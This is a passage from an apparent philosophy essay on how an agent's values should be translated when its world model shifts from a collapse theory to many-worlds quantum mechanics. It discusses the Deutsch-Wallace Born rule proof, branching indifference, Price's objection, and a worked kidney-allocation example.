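Splitting the garden in two changed how the robot's model described a branch. Other changes affect whether the model treats a branch as happening at all, and quantum mechanics is the clearest example. Suppose a device measures the spin of a particle, which can come out up or down. In a *collapse* theory, only one outcome occurs. In the *many-worlds* interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, there is no collapse. The state of the universe develops into branches that barely affect one another. Each outcome occurs in a different branch, along with a successor of the person who made the measurement.

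An agent could move from the first theory to the second without seeing anything new. Baxter (2026) argues in *Does Probability Require a Single History?* that in ordinary measurements the two theories give the same probabilities for what observers will record. Very sensitive interference experiments could in principle tell them apart.

### What "actual" covers after the shift

An ethical actualist who sees "up" gives no value to what would have happened on "down". If the actualist then adopts a world model in which people who saw "down" also exist, the same principle may lead the actualist to value what happens to them too.

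Baxter points out that in a collapse theory, "the outcome is up" can mean that a record of "up" exists somewhere or that this observer's record is "up", and that the two are always true or false together. In the many-worlds theory, a record of "up" exists whatever this observer sees. "Actual" therefore splits into two meanings, "real" and "in this branch", much as "free to leave" did.

Everett wrote that all branches are "actual". Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, thinks Everett meant only that they are all real, and proposes that "actual" should work like "here". Each branch is then actual for its own inhabitants and merely possible for everyone else. An actualist who accepts this can keep ignoring the other branches. Wilson argues that the physics does not settle which reading is right, so someone translating an actualist's utility function has to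 choose.

### Weights in place of chances

Physicists write the state after the measurement as a sum, with a number called an *amplitude* in front of each part:

$$\alpha\,|\text{up}\rangle + \beta\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

The *weight* of each part is its squared amplitude, $|\alpha|^2$ or $|\beta|^2$, and the weights add up to 1. When a branch divides, its parts share its weight in proportions fixed by physics. According to the *Born rule*, the probability of seeing an outcome equals its weight. In a collapse theory, that probability is the chance that the outcome happens. In the many-worlds theory, both outcomes happen, so it is unclear why anyone should multiply utilities by weights.

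In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to derive the Born rule from rational preferences. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) explains that he considered an agent's preferences among games whose payoffs depend on quantum measurements, and used only the parts of decision theory that do not mention probability. Wallace developed the argument into a full proof in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009).

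Suppose a spin measurement has two outcomes, up and down, with equal weight, and an agent can bet on either one for the same prize. The agent cares only about the prize, so it doesn't mind if each of its successors erases the record of the spin. After the erasure, both bets leave the universe in the same physical state, with the prize in branches of weight $\tfrac12$ and no prize in the rest. A rational agent should be indifferent between two acts that produce the same state, so it should be indifferent between the bets.

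Now suppose the prize is on an outcome of weight $\tfrac23$. The successor who gets it can make another measurement that divides this branch into two parts of weight $\tfrac13$, with the prize in both. There are now three parts of equal weight, two of them with the prize, and the first argument applies again. Only the total weight of the prize matters. Wallace then uses a standard method to assign utilities, and concludes that a rational agent maximizes

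$$EU = \sum_i w_i\,u(r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the total weight of the branches with reward $r_i$. An agent that does this makes the same bets as a one-world agent who has the same utilities and treats the weights as chances.

The argument relies on *diachronic consistency*, the principle that if the agent's successor in every branch will prefer one way of continuing to another, the agent must prefer it now.

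### Branching indifference

Dividing the prize branch was harmless only because of a further premise, *branching indifference*. Wallace writes, "An agent doesn't care about branching per se." More exactly, if a measurement would leave the agent's future selves in $N$ different macrostates (states that differ on a large scale) without changing any of their rewards, the agent is indifferent to whether the measurement takes place. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) notes that the formal axiom never mentions branching. Wallace's proof applies the axiom to erasing records as well as to dividing branches.

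An agent that gives every branch equal weight violates the premise. If a prize worth 6 is in one of two branches, this agent values the bet at 3. If the winning successor then makes a measurement that splits its branch in two, two of the three branches have the prize and the value rises to 4. The agent should therefore pay up to 1 for a measurement that benefits nobody.

Wallace gives two defences. Branching goes on constantly and nobody can control it, so nobody could act on a preference about it. There is also no definite number of branches, because the number depends on how finely one describes the state. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace, 2005) adds that the count fluctuates wildly as the description gets finer, though Wallace keeps this unpublished paper online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it. A count of branches therefore has the same defect as the robot's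 count of states, and weights avoid it in the same way.

Wilson finds neither defence conclusive. Some choices may cause more branching than others, and one situation can definitely contain more people than another even if neither has an exact number. If God offered to create distant copies of our solar system with happy inhabitants, many ethical theories would count that as a reason to accept, and it is unclear why copies in other branches should be different. Counting them would have drastic consequences. *Ethics in Many Worlds* asks whether constantly splitting into vast numbers of people affects what one ought to do. If an agent added up the pleasures of all its successors, and their number doubled every hour, it would always put off a treat.

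Wilson prefers to defend the premise by reading "actual" as "in this branch". On this reading, people care about whether the actual branch contains the reward, and extra branches only add more ways it might. This defense works for anyone who already accepts the reading, but it gives people who care about everyone real no reason to accept it.

### Price's objection

The philosopher Huw Price accepts that an agent could follow the weights but denies that rationality requires it. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (Price, 2008), he imagines losing a leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that the operation will go wrong. He would agree. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. This bothers him much more than the risk did, and hearing that the copy is in a branch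 of very low weight doesn't reassure him.

Price argues that in a one-outcome world, we give little weight to an unlikely victim because we are confident no such victim will exist. In the many-worlds theory, the victim certainly exists, so giving the victim little weight needs some other justification. He sums up the general point as "Where goes ontology, there goes possible preference." An agent that comes to believe in many real branches can care about how goods are distributed among them.

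Such an agent may even reject an option that is better for some and worse for nobody. Price compares leaving \$1,000 to each of seven children with leaving \$1,100 to each of six and \$1,000 to the seventh. Many people would choose the equal bequest.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves treats weights as a *caring measure*, a measure of how much an agent cares about each branch. She replied to Price that a person's successors in different branches are all that person, whereas seven children are seven people. Price answered that decision theory needs only the person who is choosing now, who can care about anyone's future. Greaves's reply is also weak when the goods go to different people to begin with, as kidneys do. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* gives the proof the modest role of illustrating that the Born rule is a coherent position for someone who has already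 accepted it.

Wallace replied that an agent with Price's concerns can assign much lower utilities to terrible outcomes and still average by weight. An agent that refuses any risk of a terrible outcome, however small its weight, violates the requirement that tiny changes in weight not reverse a preference. But that problem also arises in ordinary decision theory, where one can handle it with infinite utilities.

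This reply works better for a horror of having no legs than for a concern for equality. If Price lowers the utility of having no legs, he lowers it by the same amount whether his counterparts have two legs or none. Someone who objects to the gap between Price and his counterparts needs to score the whole set of branches.

### The kidney, a quantum coin and a digit of pi

The hospital with one kidney and two equal claimants can now choose among three procedures. It can give the kidney to Ann outright. It can measure a particle's spin, with up and down equally weighted, and give the kidney to Ann if the result is up and to Bob if it is down. Or it can calculate a digit of pi that nobody knows yet, and give the kidney to Ann if the digit is even and to Bob if it is odd.

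In a one-outcome model, both lotteries give each patient equal odds as far as anyone can tell, and one patient gets the kidney. In the many-worlds model, the spin measurement gives the kidney to Ann in branches of weight $\tfrac12$ and to Bob in the others. The digit of pi is the same in every branch, so if the law has long specified which digit to use and which patient wins if it is even, the same patient wins in every branch except those of tiny weight where the computer makes a mistake. If the staff chose the digit on a whim, their choices might have differed between branches, and so might the winner.

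An ordinary coin is harder to classify. Wallace thinks chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, are probably the main source of branching. A coin toss might therefore send the kidney to different patients in different branches, but nobody knows the weights of those branches.

Suppose a weighted-average agent gives 10 to any branch in which one patient is saved. An equality-minded agent starts from the same 10 and subtracts up to 4 for inequality. Let $w_{\text{Ann}}$ and $w_{\text{Bob}}$ be the shares of what really happens in which each patient gets the kidney. This agent's score is

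$$10 - 4\,|w_{\text{Ann}} - w_{\text{Bob}}|$$

In the one-outcome model, one share is always 1 and the other is 0. For comparison, the last row of the table shows someone who values each patient having an objective chance, even if that chance is never realized, and who treats weights as chances in the many-worlds model.

| Agent and model | Outright gift | Quantum coin | Digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
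| Weighted average, either model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equality-minded, one outcome | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Equality-minded, many worlds | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Values objective chances, either model | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose that using the quantum coin costs 1. The weighted-average agent refuses to pay in both models. The equality-minded agent refuses in the one-outcome model, where the coin would leave 5, and pays in the many-worlds model, where it leaves 9. Before and after the shift, this agent counts only what is real, so its principle hasn't changed. The agent that values unrealized chances pays in both models. An agent with a branch-dependent utility can therefore make the same choices after this shift, while an actualist's choices change.

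*Inequality Penalty*, a summary of remarks by the physicist Sean Carroll, suggests that even people who dislike risk should choose differently if they believe in many worlds, but this does not follow if they avoid gambles for the usual reason, that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Their utility function already includes this, so averaging utility by branch weight gives the same choices as averaging it by probability.

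Papineau and Rowe (2023), in *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, argue that accepting many worlds should change our choices when people's claims are unequal. Ann and Bill are in pain for a week, and one dose of a drug would relieve 6 units of Ann's pain or 4 of Bill's. Giving it to Ann relieves 6. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance relieves $0.6 \cdot 6 + 0.4 \cdot 4 = 5.2$ on average. They think the lottery is pointless if only one outcome happens, because a chance that comes to nothing does Bill no good. If every outcome happens, a quantum lottery shares real relief between Ann and Bill, and it is better than giving Ann the drug if that fairness is worth more than the 0.8 units of relief lost.

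Papineau and Rowe compare this with giving the drug to Ann in 60% of the weeks of a year and to Bill in the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because in the weekly case Bill himself lives through both the good weeks and the bad ones. In the branches where Ann wins, Bill gets nothing, and he could ask what good it does him that a counterpart feels better. Papineau and Rowe have Ann make a similar complaint about mere chances. They need the further ethical claim that a real counterpart's relief counts towards fairness to Bill.

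The equality-minded agent also faces a problem like that of Machina's mother. If the quantum coin favours Bob, staff who look only at their own branch are indifferent about who gets the kidney. Diachronic consistency then requires the hospital to have been indifferent beforehand between following the coin and giving the kidney to Ann in every branch, but it scores the first option 10 and the second 6. Like the mother, the staff can avoid the conflict by counting the other branch.

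Wallace considers someone who would rather toss a coin than choose which of two friends gets the last square of chocolate, and he redescribes the outcomes as Broome did. If the hospital does the same, it meets the conditions of his theorem and maximizes a weighted average. But the equality-minded agent gave "Bob, after a quantum toss" a utility of 6 in the old model and gives it 10 in the new one. The theorem covers how an agent should combine its utilities across branches, but not whether those utilities should stay the same when it starts to believe in the branches. Wallace accepts that an agent may change them for ethical reasons, though he is not inclined to do so himself.

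### Whether choices should survive the shift

The quantum coin provides a test for any method of translating values. Let $P_M(o \mid \pi)$ be the probability, in model $M$, of the sequence of observations $o$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. One could require a translation to satisfy *invariance of choice*:

$$\text{if } P_M(o \mid \pi) = P_{M^*}(o \mid \pi) \text{ for all } o \text{ and } \pi, \text{ then } U \text{ and } U^* \text{ rank all policies alike}$$

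Here $U$ is the old utility function and $U^*$ is its translation into the new model $M^*$. The weighted-average agent passes, and the equality-minded agent fails.

The requirement keeps an agent from changing its behaviour for no good reason. No observation can favour either of two such models, so an agent that fails the test might change its choices because of an elegant argument or a programmer's convenience, as in the example of the two models of a drug. A company that sold quantum coins could profit by persuading hospitals of the many-worlds theory, and no hospital's results would reveal a mistake. Papineau and Rowe report that defenders of the theory generally expect it to leave rational choices unchanged. Wilson supports this expectation by arguing that, if the theory is true, much of what people have always called chance was branch weight, so they formed their ordinary attitudes to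 risk in a branching world.

However, if invariance holds for every pair of models that predict the same observations, an agent's ranking of policies can depend only on the observations those policies produce. That brings back the approach de Blanc rejected, in which utility depends only on the agent's inputs. Suppose an agent can launch a passenger ship that will never send back a signal. In one model the passengers live, and in another they die once they are out of range. Both models predict the same observations, so invariance requires the agent to prefer launching in both or in neither. Anyone who cares about the passengers should reject that requirement.

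Invariance also makes an agent's choices depend on the model it started with. Suppose one equality-minded agent starts with a one-outcome model and another starts with many worlds. The first refuses to pay for the quantum coin, and the second pays. If both end up believing in many worlds, invariance requires the first to keep refusing and the second to keep paying, although they now have the same beliefs and the same concern for equality.

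It is also uncertain whether the requirement applies to this shift. If the interference experiments that Baxter mentions count as observations, collapse and many-worlds theories make some different predictions. If only experiments that people can run today count, an agent might have to revise its values when better laboratories make new experiments possible.

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, go further and argue that the many-worlds theory cannot account for the Born rule, whether its defenders postulate the rule, derive it or infer it from experience. They compare branches to marbles in a jar where 43 of 100 are red. They argue that this fraction is not a probability until somebody picks a marble, and nothing picks a branch. If they are right, the theory does not predict what experimenters see, and an agent has no reason to adopt it. Baxter replies that one can postulate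 probabilities for what each future observer will find in their own records. If a dealer shuffles four aces and gives one to each of four players, somebody is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a one-in-four chance.

A narrower requirement avoids the problem of the ship. An agent's choices may change when its beliefs about what is real change, but should stay the same when it changes only how it represents the world. Suppose the equality-minded agent gives the many-worlds theory a probability $q$. The quantum coin is then worth $10q + 6(1-q) - 1 = 5 + 4q$ after its cost, and an outright gift is worth 6, so the agent pays for the coin only if $q$ is above $\tfrac14$. If its programmers switch it to many-worlds equations because they are easier to compute, $q$ should not change, and the hospital should allocate its next kidney as it would have before the switch.
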